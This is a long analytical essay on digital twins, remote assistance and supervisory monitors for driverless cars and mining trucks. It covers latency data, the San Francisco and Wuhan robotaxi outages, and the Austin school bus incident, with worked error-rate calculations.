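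In their example, a car was turning left at a T-junction across the path of an oncoming car. As the two got closer, the safety operator took over and slowed down, and the oncoming car went through first at 19 km/h. In the twin, the software kept going and turned ahead of the oncoming car, braking more gently than the operator had, and the simulated oncoming car slowed down to let it pass. Cui and colleagues treat the operator's takeover as inappropriate.

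The verdict depends almost entirely on the simulated driver's decision to yield. The real driver never faced that choice, because the operator gave way. Some drivers would have slowed down, and others would have sped up to get through first. The platform can simulate drivers who speed up. In another test, a car going straight through an intersection accelerated from 9 to 12 km/h to claim the right of way, and the software under test failed to slow down for it.

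A single simulated future is therefore weak evidence that a takeover was unnecessary. It would be better to simulate the junction a thousand times with different drivers, based on recordings of how people behave there. If the software got through safely in 990 runs and crashed in ten, the operator was right to step in, because a crash is far worse than losing a few seconds to an unnecessary takeover.

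The method is more convincing when the software fails. If the software hits an oncoming car even though that car's driver is trying to let it pass, the takeover was almost certainly justified, and the engineers have found a real fault.

Cui and colleagues also cite statistics in which drivers chose to start 77% of takeovers without a system failure, and they present this as a sign of excessive caution. The figure doesn't show how many of those takeovers were unnecessary, because a safety driver is supposed to act before the system fails.

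To measure how closely the platform reproduces real driving, the researchers ran five kinds of scenario with real cars, rebuilt each one with a mixture of real and virtual elements, and compared the results.

| Scenario | Correlation (1 is perfect) | Root mean squared error (0 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Following another car | 0.993 | 0.247 |
| Changing lane | 0.985 | 0.393 |
| Turning left across traffic | 0.989 | 0.378 |
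| Roundabout | 0.985 | 0.431 |
| Junction without signals | 0.990 | 0.445 |

The correlations look excellent, but correlation is a lenient test, since a copy that always drives 5 km/h too fast would correlate perfectly with the real car's speed. The errors are hard to interpret because Cui and colleagues processed the recordings in two ways before comparing them. They first stretched or compressed the recordings in time to align them as closely as possible. This removes harmless variation between runs, but it can also hide a car that reaches the junction a second late, which can change who goes first. They then combined positions, speeds and accelerations into a few variables, so an error of 0.378 can't be read as 38 centimetres.

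The platform's trajectories also wobbled more than the real ones. Cui and colleagues mainly blame delays in the system and simplified models of the surrounding vehicles.

In another of their tests, three real and three virtual cars cooperated to cross an intersection, using a method that had worked well in simulation. After about four seconds, one car stopped in the middle. A second car had braked more gently than its simulated version, because comfort is given more weight in real cars, and this slight difference was enough to trigger the first car's emergency response. All six cars crossed safely, but the simulation had not predicted the stop.

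### Blind spots

Suppose that the copy reproduces the car's movement perfectly and that a child is standing behind the van. If the car's sensors cannot detect the child, the data sent to the artificial world will not include the child. The virtual vehicles can then simulate a hundred ways of passing the van, and all of them may appear safe. Because every simulation uses the same incomplete data, their agreement is not an independent check on whether passing the van is safe.

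A twin that depends only on the car's sensors can still catch some mistakes. It can detect that the planned path runs through an object the car has detected, or that a cyclist present a second ago has disappeared from the data without riding away. It can also add an imaginary child behind the van and recommend a lower speed in case there is a real one. This is useful, but the car's onboard software can do the same, and neither system can determine whether a child is actually there.

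The twin can contain information that the car lacks only if it also receives data from other sources on the street, such as roadside sensors or other vehicles. At the Shanghai site, for example, roadside units with cameras, radar and lidar cover more than a kilometre. They track ordinary cars that transmit nothing, and send those cars' positions to the automated cars. The site can also test warnings about pedestrians and about hazards that are out of a car's sight. Such warnings would help with the child behind the van if a roadside unit were placed where it could detect the child.

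Cui and colleagues report that the twin stays within 10 centimetres of what the sensors detect. This figure measures how closely the twin matches the sensor data, which may be wrong. If the roadside unit misses a pedestrian, that pedestrian is absent from both the data and the twin, so the reported error does not increase. The positions in the twin are also slightly out of date by the time they reach the car, and at 50 km/h a car travels 10 centimetres in less than a hundredth of a second.

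Extra sensors can still make a big difference if they fail for different reasons. If a car misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and a roadside unit misses one in 50, both would miss only one in 50,000 if their failures were independent. In practice, their failures would often be related. Thick fog affects cameras on both cars and lamp posts, and two recognition models trained on similar images may both fail to recognise a child in a dinosaur costume. There would still be a gain, but it would be smaller and limited to places with roadside equipment.

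### Live monitors that need no virtual street

Much of the recent work on digital twins for driving is about testing. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) reconstructs real situations, maps how danger varies over space and time, and uses the map to train and assess driving software.

Researchers who want to catch errors while a car is driving often use simpler monitors, the simplest of which are rules. A rule can use time to collision, which is the distance to another vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car that is 20 metres from another and closing at 8 metres per second has 2.5 seconds left. *EvoEye* (2026) describes such rules as efficient and easy to interpret. Its own monitor learns from signals inside several parts of the driving software, because a failure may come from how those parts interact.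 The monitor then searches for situations in which it fails to detect trouble, and learns from those too.

Other monitors look for signs that the software can't handle a situation. SelfOracle, from 2020, uses a network that compresses a camera picture and tries to rebuild it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the scene is unlike those in the training data. According to *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), SelfOracle detected 77% of misbehaviours. A later monitor, MarMot, did better by checking relations that should always hold, which doesn't require knowing the correct steering angle. For example, software that steers left in one scene should steer right in its mirror image.

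Some new driving models write out their reasoning before they act. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) monitors whether the path such a model plans matches its own description of the manoeuvre. This can reveal an error when the model writes that it will slow down for a van but plans to keep its speed. The check can miss the error if the model has overlooked a child, because the reasoning and the path may still agree.

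The same paper mentions an approach much like a predictive vehicle. It compares the planned path with the predicted movements of nearby road users, and hands control to a backup system if they conflict. This approach needs forecasts of the next few seconds, but not an artificial world with its own drivers and society. A fair test of parallel driving would run the virtual vehicles and a monitor like this on the same drives, and count the dangerous plans each caught and the false alarms each raised.

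### Mining trucks

An open-pit mine is much easier to copy than a city. The operator controls who enters, the trucks follow a few known routes, and there are few kinds of road user. Waytous, a Chinese company that automates mining trucks, has ties to the group behind parallel driving. Long Chen, who co-wrote both papers on the digital quadruplet, has listed Waytous as an affiliation.

Teng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario Engineering for Autonomous Transportation*, point out that in mines the road and the banks beside it consist of the same material, which makes the edge hard for software to detect. Trucks and shovels also often work within centimetres of each other. The team tested its system at two coal mines in Inner Mongolia: Baorixile, where winter temperatures can fall to −50°C, and Haerwusu, where wind fills the air with sand and dust.

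At both mines, the new system needed far fewer takeovers than an older automated system and moved material more efficiently, but it was still less efficient than expert human drivers. It had the most trouble in complex places such as loading and dumping areas, where experts had to take over remotely, which slowed the work.

This is better evidence than the Changshu plots because it comes from working mines and includes a baseline, but it is still weak evidence about live guidance. The new system changed how the software processed sensor data, along with the training data, calibration and testing, so any of these changes could have reduced the takeovers. Teng and colleagues describe using the artificial mine mainly to supply training data and help calibrate the models, which is rehearsal rather than live guidance. The remaining takeovers happened in some of the places where a copy would have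 to be accurate to within centimetres.

Ge, Yang and colleagues (2026), including Chen and Fei-Yue Wang, report better productivity from a newer project in *A Theoretical and Technical Framework for Roboticized Mining and Hauling*. Their system combines sensors on the trucks and at the roadside with what they call parallel control. They report a demonstration in which 100 trucks reached 110% of the transport efficiency of a system with human drivers, and 1,000 hours of operation without a fault.

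These are strong results for driverless trucks, but other driverless trucks have achieved similar ones. *Automation and AI Technology in Surface Mining* (2023) cites a report that the mining company Rio Tinto's automated trucks in Australia outperformed its manned fleet by 14% on average. Driverless trucks need no breaks or shift changes, which gives them an advantage with or without virtual counterparts. Someone would have to run the same trucks with the artificial world's guidance switched off to show that it contributed to the gain.

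The artificial mine may well help most with dispatching. *OpenMines* (2024), co-written by a Waytous employee, describes a "Parallel Mining System" based on Wang's ACP method that models the whole fleet and coordinates it. The dispatch software assigns a driverless truck a loading area when it leaves the parking area, and later a place to unload. Hauling can account for half of a mine's operating costs, so shorter queues can save a lot of money. For dispatching, the copy only has to predict roughly how long each queue will be, and if it is wrong, a truck waits a few extra minutes at a shovel.

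## Whether delay and lost connections make remote guidance unsafe

Even a perfect virtual copy shows the street as it was a moment ago, and the car has moved by the time any advice arrives. This delay is acceptable for a truck queuing at a mine but may be unsafe for a car in moving traffic.

### Where the time goes

Suppose a child steps out from behind a van and the car depends on outside help to respond. As in remote driving, the car must record the scene, compress the data and send them. A person or the virtual vehicles then decide what to do, and the answer must travel back before the car can brake. At 15 frames a second, just recording the child can take up to 67 milliseconds, and at 50 km/h the car travels 13.9 metres during each second of delay.

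| Delay | What it might consist of | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 150 ms | One leg over a good connection | 2.1 m |
| 250 ms | One leg over a slower connection | 3.5 m |
| 500 ms | Two legs of 250 ms | 6.9 m |
| 1.5 s | Two legs of 250 ms and one second of human thought | 21 m |

Braking at 5 metres per second squared then takes another 19 metres, so the car stops about 40 metres from where it was when the child appeared.

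Human thought accounts for 14 of the 21 metres in the last row, so replacing the person with software would save more than any improvement to the network. This is an argument for the artificial world. If the virtual vehicles needed only 50 milliseconds to decide, the car would travel 7.6 metres before it responded. For emergency braking, though, the car's own computer responds faster than either a remote person or the artificial world, because it doesn't depend on a network. If it finishes its loop within the 100 to 200 milliseconds that Humnabadkar and colleagues allow, the car travels only 1.4 to 2.8 metres.

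Delay matters less when the car has already stopped, but the scene keeps changing while it waits. In 1.5 seconds, a cyclist at 18 km/h moves 7.5 metres, and a car on the cross street at 50 km/h moves 21 metres. An assistant who sees a gap in the traffic and answers "go now" may be approving a gap that has already closed. "Go when the road is clear" is safer because the car can use its own sensors to time its move. A long wait can also make the original problem worse. For example, other cars may pull up behind the stopped car within a minute and prevent it from reversing away from an obstacle.

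### The companies' figures

Senator Markey asked the seven American companies for their average and worst-case latency. Most gave at least one figure for one-way latency. The round-trip times below assume equal delay in each direction, except for Motional, which reported each direction separately.

| Company | One-way latency | Round trip | Distance at 50 km/h during the round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
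| Waymo, American centres | 150 ms | 300 ms | 4.2 m |
| Waymo, overseas centres | 250 ms | 500 ms | 6.9 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 400 ms | 5.6 m |
| May Mobility, average | 100–140 ms | 200–280 ms | 2.8–3.9 m |
| May Mobility, worst case | 500 ms | 1,000 ms | 13.9 m |
| Zoox, worst case | 333 ms | 666 ms | 9.3 m |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back | 380 ms | 5.3 m |
| Aurora and Tesla | None given | – | – |

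Motional's figures suggest that it is often wrong to assume both legs take the same time. The outward leg takes longer, probably because video from several cameras contains much more data than a short answer. If the other companies measured only that leg, their real round trips are shorter than the table suggests.

Waymo told Senator Edward J. Markey that physical distance matters less than network quality. His office replied that Waymo's own figure for delay is two-thirds higher overseas than in the United States. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal needs at least 60 milliseconds to cover the roughly 12,000 kilometres between Arizona and the Philippines. Distance could therefore explain more than half of the extra 100 milliseconds, which supports the senator's point. Whether the extra delay makes Waymo's cars less safe depends on what the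 assistants do.

### The 300-millisecond figure

Markey's office writes that a latency of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, citing *Teleoperation* (Neumeier, Wintersberger and colleagues, 2019). In that study, 28 people drove remotely in a simulator, in several driving scenarios, and the researchers measured how well they drove and how heavy they found the workload. Their performance was already worse at a delay of about 300 milliseconds, and they lost confidence in remote driving as the study went on. Varying the delay did not consistently make their driving worse.

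This result doesn't justify the word "dangerous", because driving somewhat worse in a simulator is not the same as crashing. A study of 28 people is also too small to fix a precise limit, and it doesn't show that 250 milliseconds is safe.

The 300-millisecond figure is also best compared with the companies' round-trip latencies rather than their one-way latencies, because a remote driver experiences the whole delay between turning the wheel and seeing the car turn. By that measure, most of the companies in the table would be at or above the level where driving got worse, if their staff were driving.

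Remote assistants mostly don't drive the cars. A remote driver makes small corrections all the time, and each one depends on seeing the result of the last. With a long delay, the driver keeps turning because the car doesn't seem to have responded, then has to steer back. An assistant who confirms which lane the cones close makes a single decision, so delay doesn't cause this kind of overcorrection. Markey's office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance. There may be no single threshold, because the danger depends on how long the advice stays true and how well the car checks it.

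The latency figure matters most for Tesla, which lets its staff drive cars remotely but did not give Markey a figure. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, a car moves 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, enough to turn a near miss with a fence into a collision. Nobody outside Tesla can tell whether delay contributed to its remote drivers' crashes.

### A cloud twin on a Tokyo campus

Kui Wang, Yu and colleagues, who are separate from Fei-Yue Wang's group, measured the delay of a working digital twin that sends decisions to a real driverless car. *Digital Twins for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes their test on a campus of the Tokyo Institute of Technology.

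Roadside units with lidar stood at three corners of a square of campus roads. Each unit detected and tracked people and vehicles and sent the results to a server, which maintained the twin and calculated how crowded each road was. The car drove at 15 km/h and requested a route from the server when it came within 2.9 metres of a junction. The server sent the car straight on if the road ahead was clear, or on a longer route to the left if people and vehicles were crowding it. The car downloaded the route as a series of points and followed it using its own lidar, planning and control software.

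The abstract reports a reliability of 99.53% and a latency 3.36% below the 100 milliseconds that 3GPP, which sets mobile phone standards, recommends for sharing such information. The 99.53% is the share of data packets that reached the server from the roadside units over the campus's wired network, so it doesn't measure the wireless connection to the car, which is more likely to fail. The longest delay for a route request was 96.61 milliseconds, which is 3.39% below the recommended limit rather than the 3.36% given in the abstract. This delay covers the car's position check, the exchange with the server and the start of the new route, but not the time the roadside units needed to detect people and update the twin.

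The more important limitation is that the twin only chose the route, while the car itself still handled braking for pedestrians. The best route changed less than once a minute, so a route that arrived half a second late would usually have been just as good.

Even so, the delay used up some of the safety margin. The team chose 2.9 metres because a car at 15 km/h can stop comfortably in that distance, braking at about 3 metres per second squared. But the car travels 40 centimetres while it waits for the route. If it then has to stop for a pedestrian at the junction, it must brake harder, at 3.62 metres per second squared, though this is still below the 4.5 that Kui Wang and colleagues associate with emergency braking. Sending the request 40 centimetres sooner would restore the margin. At 50 km/h, the same calculation gives a comfortable stopping distance of 32 metres, and the delay adds 1.3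 metres, so the delay hardly matters when the car can send its request in advance.

### Predicting across the delay

The artificial world can compensate for delay by predicting the car's position. If the car time-stamps its messages, the artificial world can work out how old the data are, add the time its guidance will take to reach the car, and move the virtual vehicle forward by the total. The virtual vehicles would then start their simulations from where the car is predicted to be when the guidance arrives. Similarly, a remote driver's screen could show an outline of the car at its predicted position, ahead of its position in the delayed video.

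This works well for the car itself over short periods. The simplest forecast assumes that a vehicle keeps its speed. If it brakes at a rate *a* instead, the forecast is wrong by ½*at*² after *t* seconds. With hard braking at 4.5 metres per second squared from 50 km/h, the errors are:

| Delay | Position error without prediction, at steady speed | Prediction error if the vehicle brakes hard |
|---|---|---|
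| 150 ms | 2.1 m | 0.05 m |
| 250 ms | 3.5 m | 0.14 m |
| 500 ms | 6.9 m | 0.56 m |
| 1.5 s | 21 m | 5.1 m |

The error left after prediction grows with the square of the delay, so doubling the delay quadruples it. Almost no error remains at 250 milliseconds, but at 1.5 seconds, which includes time for a person to think, the error is longer than most cars.

The guided car is also easier to forecast than the van, because the artificial world can include in its forecast the commands it has already sent to the car, but has no such information about the van's driver. Small errors can also cause others. If the copy has the van leaving half a second late, every later movement around the van will be wrong too.

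Prediction can't reveal something that happened after the car sent its last message. If a child steps out 100 milliseconds later, the forecast may be wrong about the child even if it is accurate to the centimetre about everything else on the street. Advising a lower speed in advance, in case there is a child, doesn't need a fast connection and is a better use of prediction than trying to react to the child from a data centre.

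### The San Francisco power cut

The delays that have caused the most trouble on real streets lasted minutes. On 20 December 2025, a power failure blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco, including many traffic lights. Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Sometimes, though, a car sent a request to an assistant and waited for confirmation that it could go. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was much smaller.

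Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission that requests rose far above their usual volume from about 5 p.m. Answers took longer, and some cars stood at junctions while they waited. At 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and began to park the cars or call them back. It logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the commission's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. Waymo says some of these had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

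A small overload can cause such waits. Suppose 70 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. If 150 a minute arrive, the queue grows by ten every minute. After half an hour, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one takes over two minutes to reach an assistant. This 7% overload produces a delay about a thousand times longer than the extra 100 milliseconds to the Philippines. At a hearing in March 2026, city supervisors pressed Waymo about its overseas staff, and Chinmay Jain, a director of product management, replied that their location had played no part in the problem. He was very probably right about location, but that doesn't rule out a shortage of available assistants.

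The city's account is much less favorable to Waymo. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. One disabled Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and another delayed a public transport vehicle by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Firefighters who reached the failed substation at 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic, although Waymo writes that its cars had no notable trouble at dark traffic lights in the first hours.

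Waymo told KQED (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026) that its roadside staff and tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and that first responders had moved two, but the city believes first responders moved at least four. Since July 2026, California law has required companies to staff a phone line that connects first responders to a human operator within 30 seconds. That should help with the phone queue, but it doesn't guarantee that the operator can move the car.

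Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, also points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the stationary robotaxis were blocking others, so somebody had to free them in the right order. Assistants who deal with one car at a time may not see that order. A model of the whole fleet could compute it, so here something like the artificial world would have been more useful than more assistants.

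Waymo's main remedy was to reduce how often its cars request remote assistance. It can now mark a region as blacked out, and ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes Jain as saying that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at traffic lights that have lost power. A sudden rise in requests also sets off an alert, so staff can act before the queue builds up. These changes are sensible, but the car still has to receive the message about the blackout. If the mobile network fails along with the power, a car that hasn't yet received it will behave as the cars did in December and will be unable to reach remote assistance.

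A simple rule for dark traffic lights can also be wrong, because police officers may direct traffic by hand, as they did that evening. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its robotaxis for a software update in November 2026, partly because of problems at manually controlled junctions. A car that no longer requests remote help in such situations needs to handle them well on its own.

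### The Wuhan outage

The connection appears to have worked in San Francisco, but too few people were available to answer the vehicles' requests. The failure in Wuhan three months later was probably in the connection.

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. A police officer cited by Reuters (2026) said at least 100 had stopped, and the police blamed a "system failure". For *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, the journalist Zhen Wang (2026) interviewed a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated section of a ring road. His 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. The doors would open, but he stayed inside because traffic was rushing past. Nobody reported injuries, though videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the robotaxis from behind.

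The passenger received an automated message in the car about a "network issue". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the cars had more likely lost communication with the company's central system than suffered a fault in the driving software, since so many stopped at once. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix, states that the lost connection triggered a minimal-risk response, which stopped the cars where they were. Baidu has not confirmed this. As of September, it had not disclosed the cause or its fixes, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

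Fewer cars stopped in Wuhan than Waymo had in San Francisco's blackout area, but the consequences were greater. Apollo Go stayed off Wuhan's roads for about four months and returned in August to only some outer districts. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses* reported that China also stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles. The suspension lasted until July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026).

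If the communication explanation is right, what happened in Wuhan is a warning for parallel driving in particular. A fault in a shared data centre affects every car that depends on it at once, whereas faults in individual cars usually affect one car at a time and other traffic can get round it. The shared fault also disables the system that would organise the rescue. Backup servers and a second mobile network would make this less likely, but they would not help if the same faulty software update went to both the main and backup servers.

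### What the car has to do alone

The cars in Wuhan may have done what their designers intended, since SAE International's definition of a minimal risk condition includes stopping in a traffic lane. But a stationary car on an elevated ring road at night can be a serious danger.

Smith has argued for years that the definition needs a minimum level of safety below which a stop should not count. He thinks a car that stops in a live lane to wait for help, where a human driver would not, should arguably count as Level 3 instead of Level 4. His point seems right, but Level 3 is an odd label for a car with nobody in it to take over, and it would be simpler to call the design inadequate for that road.

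Several companies told Markey that if their cars can't reach a remote assistant in time, they seek a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling off to the side. His office takes this as evidence that the cars rely on remote staff. The cars do rely on staff to finish some trips, but a car that can always pull over doesn't rely on them to avoid a crash. The office makes a stronger point when it adds that this approach assumes the car can get off the road without guidance.

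China's regulators have moved in the same direction. According to Phoenix's article, the June draft of a mandatory national standard required the automated driving system to handle a poor connection or failed remote assistance with its own local software, rather than leave it to remote staff. According to 唐 and 周's (2026) Xinhua report, *自动驾驶系统安全要求国家标准发布*, the authorities have since approved the standard, which covers Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles and is due to take effect on 1 July 2027.

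A driverless car on public roads must always detect and avoid other road users without help. It must also detect when its connection has failed or its guidance is out of date, and should then keep driving until it reaches somewhere reasonably safe to stop. It should handle foreseeable situations, such as traffic lights that are out, without needing permission.

The principle of keeping the real vehicle as simple as possible is hard to reconcile with these requirements. Suppose a car loses its connection in the middle lane of a busy road and needs 20 seconds to reach the side at an average of 30 km/h. It has to drive about 170 metres, change lanes, and detect motorcycles approaching from behind. On an elevated road with no shoulder, it may have to continue to the next exit. To do this, it needs nearly all the equipment of an ordinary robotaxi. Even the car on the Tokyo campus, which never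 exceeded 15 km/h, had its own lidar and a computer that could drive it.

A simple vehicle remains plausible only where stopping on the spot is nearly always safe, as on a closed mine road. Elsewhere, the artificial world can still help a capable car by sending it routes, warnings and speed advice. But losing that help must not leave the car in more danger than never having had it. If a car normally passes parked vans at 30 km/h because a roadside unit confirms that nobody is behind them, it has to slow down as soon as the confirmations stop.

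## Who decides when the car and its supervisor disagree

Guidance that arrives on time can still contradict the car's own plan. A virtual vehicle may recommend 20 km/h beside the parked van when the car's planner has set 30, or a remote assistant may tell a car to go when its software plans to wait. Engineers have to decide beforehand which prevails. Liu and colleagues do not settle this in their papers on the digital quadruplet, although the choice determines how much harm one bad recommendation can do.

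### Three rules for a disagreement

The simplest rule is that the car must follow the supervisor's commands. Remote driving comes close to this rule because the person's steering replaces the software's, but Tesla's cars still limit the speed and must grant access first.

Another rule lets the car reject its supervisor's guidance. Waymo, Aurora and May Mobility all say their systems work this way. A virtual vehicle would work under the same rule if the real car were free to reject its recommendations.

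Under the strictest rule, either side can stop the car, so it moves only when both agree. On some railways, a train likewise leaves the platform only when the guard has given the signal and the driver is satisfied that the line is clear.

Emergency braking has to stay outside all three. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said the car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). At a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, that takes about a second. No supervisor could have looked, decided and replied in that time, so even a binding command to proceed must leave the car free to brake.

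The rules therefore matter for slower decisions, such as whether a stationary car should start moving.

### What each rule costs

This example uses invented error rates for hard cases in which a stopped car must either wait or go. When the car should wait, its software wrongly goes 1% of the time and the supervisor wrongly tells it to go 2% of the time. When the car should go, the software wrongly waits 5% of the time and the supervisor wrongly tells it to wait 3% of the time.

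| Rule | Wrongly proceeds | Wrongly stops |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor's command binds | 2% | 3% |
| The car may refuse any command | 1% | 5% |
| Either may impose a stop | 0.02% | 7.85% |

The first row is the supervisor's own record. The last row assumes that the two make their mistakes independently. When the car should stop, both wrongly choose to proceed in 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02% of cases. When it should go, neither side objects in 0.95 × 0.97 = 92.15% of cases, so it stops needlessly in the other 7.85%.

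The middle row is the least realistic because it describes a car that always acts on its own first judgement, whatever the supervisor answers. A real car requests help because its software is unsure, and the answer then changes what it does. The true rates could be better or worse than 1% and 5%, depending on how much weight the software gives the answer.

The either-may-stop rule prevents 198 wrongful moves that a binding supervisor would allow in every 10,000 cases where the car should wait, but adds 485 needless stops in every 10,000 where it should go. If both kinds of case are equally common, the rule is better when one wrongful move does more harm than about two and a half needless stops. If cases where the car should go are 100 times as common, the threshold rises to about 245 needless stops. The rule is still an easy choice when a wrongful move might hit a child, but the choice is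 harder when the worst outcome is a scratched bumper in a car park.

The calculation also treats a needless stop as a small, fixed nuisance. Stopping on an elevated ring road can be dangerous, however, and a car may stop somewhere it should leave. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene with no cones around it. According to Zoox's recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the car braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed under the guidance of a remote assistant. Its software had failed to respond properly to the smoke, so there was little reason to trust it to decide whether to stay. If the car could have vetoed the move indefinitely, it might have stayed in the firefighters' way.

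A veto on moving needs some way to end, perhaps a second person who can overrule it after a minute. But any override that a person can use could also release a car that needs to stay stopped.

### When both make the same mistake

The figure of 0.02% depends almost entirely on independence. The general formula is

*P*(both wrong) = *P*(car wrong) × *P*(supervisor wrong, given that the car is wrong)

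If the car and the supervisor err independently, the last term is the supervisor's usual 2% error rate. It is higher if the supervisor tends to err in the same situations as the car.

| Share of the car's wrongful moves that the supervisor would also approve | Both wrong |
|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 0.02% |
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.5% |
| 100% | 1% |

In the bottom row, the supervisor approves every wrongful move the car would have made alone. If the needless stops also overlap completely, their rate falls back to 5%, and the pair performs exactly like the car alone. Even a correlation of 0.1 between the car's errors and the supervisor's, where 0 means no association, raises the joint error at these rates to about 0.16%, eight times the figure for independent errors.

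A virtual vehicle built from the car's own data inherits the car's blind spots, which is a serious problem when it supervises that car. A 2% error rate might look excellent in a test, yet include every case in which the car is wrong. Tests of a virtual supervisor should therefore measure how often it catches the car's actual mistakes, which its overall accuracy doesn't show.

Shared software can cause the same trouble even when the data are good. Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 cars in December 2025 because they stopped for school buses and then drove on too early. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had a long-standing feature that keeps them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a bus sometimes calculated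 that it was in the bus's way and moved off to clear the road. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph and then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

The cars had detected the buses, so a roadside camera that also detected them would have added nothing. A virtual vehicle running the same prediction software, or any other Waymo car with that release, would probably have made the same error and approved the move.

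An older version of the software might have been a better supervisor than a perfect copy of the new one. Waymo found the behaviour only in the August release and later ones, so a virtual vehicle still running July's version would presumably have kept waiting, and the disagreement would have alerted an engineer. But every deliberate improvement would also produce disagreements, and somebody would have to sort through them.

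A person is probably less likely than a second program to make the same mistakes as the car, because people learn to recognize things like school buses differently from software. But a remote assistant sees through the car's cameras and answers whatever question the car's software sends, so the assistant's errors are only partly independent of the car's.

### The school bus in Austin

The best-documented disagreement between a driverless car and its remote assistant happened in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

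At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up students. It flashed its red lights and extended the two stop arms on the driver's side. The street has two through lanes in each direction, no central divider and a speed limit of 35 mph. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

An empty Waymo car, a Jaguar I-Pace, was coming the other way in the left eastbound through lane and was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the westbound lane next to it. The Waymo car sent a prompt to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed in the right eastbound lane before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".

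The Waymo car drove on past the stopped bus while the stop arms were still out, and a vehicle behind it did the same. Six vehicles in all passed the bus. Nobody crashed, but Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop on a road like this and stay stopped.

According to Shepardson's Reuters report, the passing traffic prompted the car to request help. That is plausible, but the board gives only the order of events, not what triggered the request.

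The software was right to stop the car. Waymo had finished installing its school bus fix two months earlier, and the car stayed stopped until a person gave it a wrong answer. Under the rule Waymo describes, the car could have rejected that answer, but it did not. A rule that let either side impose a stop would have kept the car stopped.

### The assurance that cars reject unsafe advice

All seven companies that Senator Markey questioned assured him that their systems would ignore dangerous advice, but his office cites the Austin incident as a reason to doubt those assurances. The companies' wording varies. Interiano writes that Aurora's system would not accept a recommendation if doing so were unsafe. May Mobility's system must validate and approve every suggestion before acting on it. Waymo wrote only that its system *can* reject suggestions if it deems that appropriate, a weaker promise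 that the Austin incident doesn't strictly contradict.

Much also depends on what counts as unsafe. In the December recall report, Waymo pointed out that a car driving past a stopped bus could still detect and avoid people with its full set of sensors. By that standard, the car in Austin may have judged the advice safe because nobody was in its path. But drivers have to stop for a school bus because a child could still step into the road, so checking for obstacles can't replace the rule.

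The assistant in Austin was also answering a question that the car could not resolve itself. Requesting help is useful only if the car accepts at least some of the answers, but if it accepted all of them, they would in practice be binding.

A better design would treat the answer as evidence. Suppose the software puts the chance that the bus's signals are active at 90%. As before, the assistant is wrong in 2% of cases where the car should wait and in 3% of cases where it should go. After a "no", the chance that the signals are active is

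(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.97) = 16%

A "no" from a very reliable assistant should therefore lower the estimate a lot but still leave it far too high for the car to drive past. A second "no" from someone who judged the scene independently would bring it down to about 0.4%, though the bus might well have left by then. If the software had started at 50%, a single "no" would have reduced the chance to 2%, which may still be too high when children are nearby.

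The board has not published the software's confidence level or how it weighed the answer, so nobody outside the investigation and Waymo can tell whether the car did a calculation like this badly or followed the answer without doing one. The incident shows that the safeguard can fail, but not how often cars successfully reject bad advice, since those cases leave the board nothing to investigate.

### Explanations and later findings

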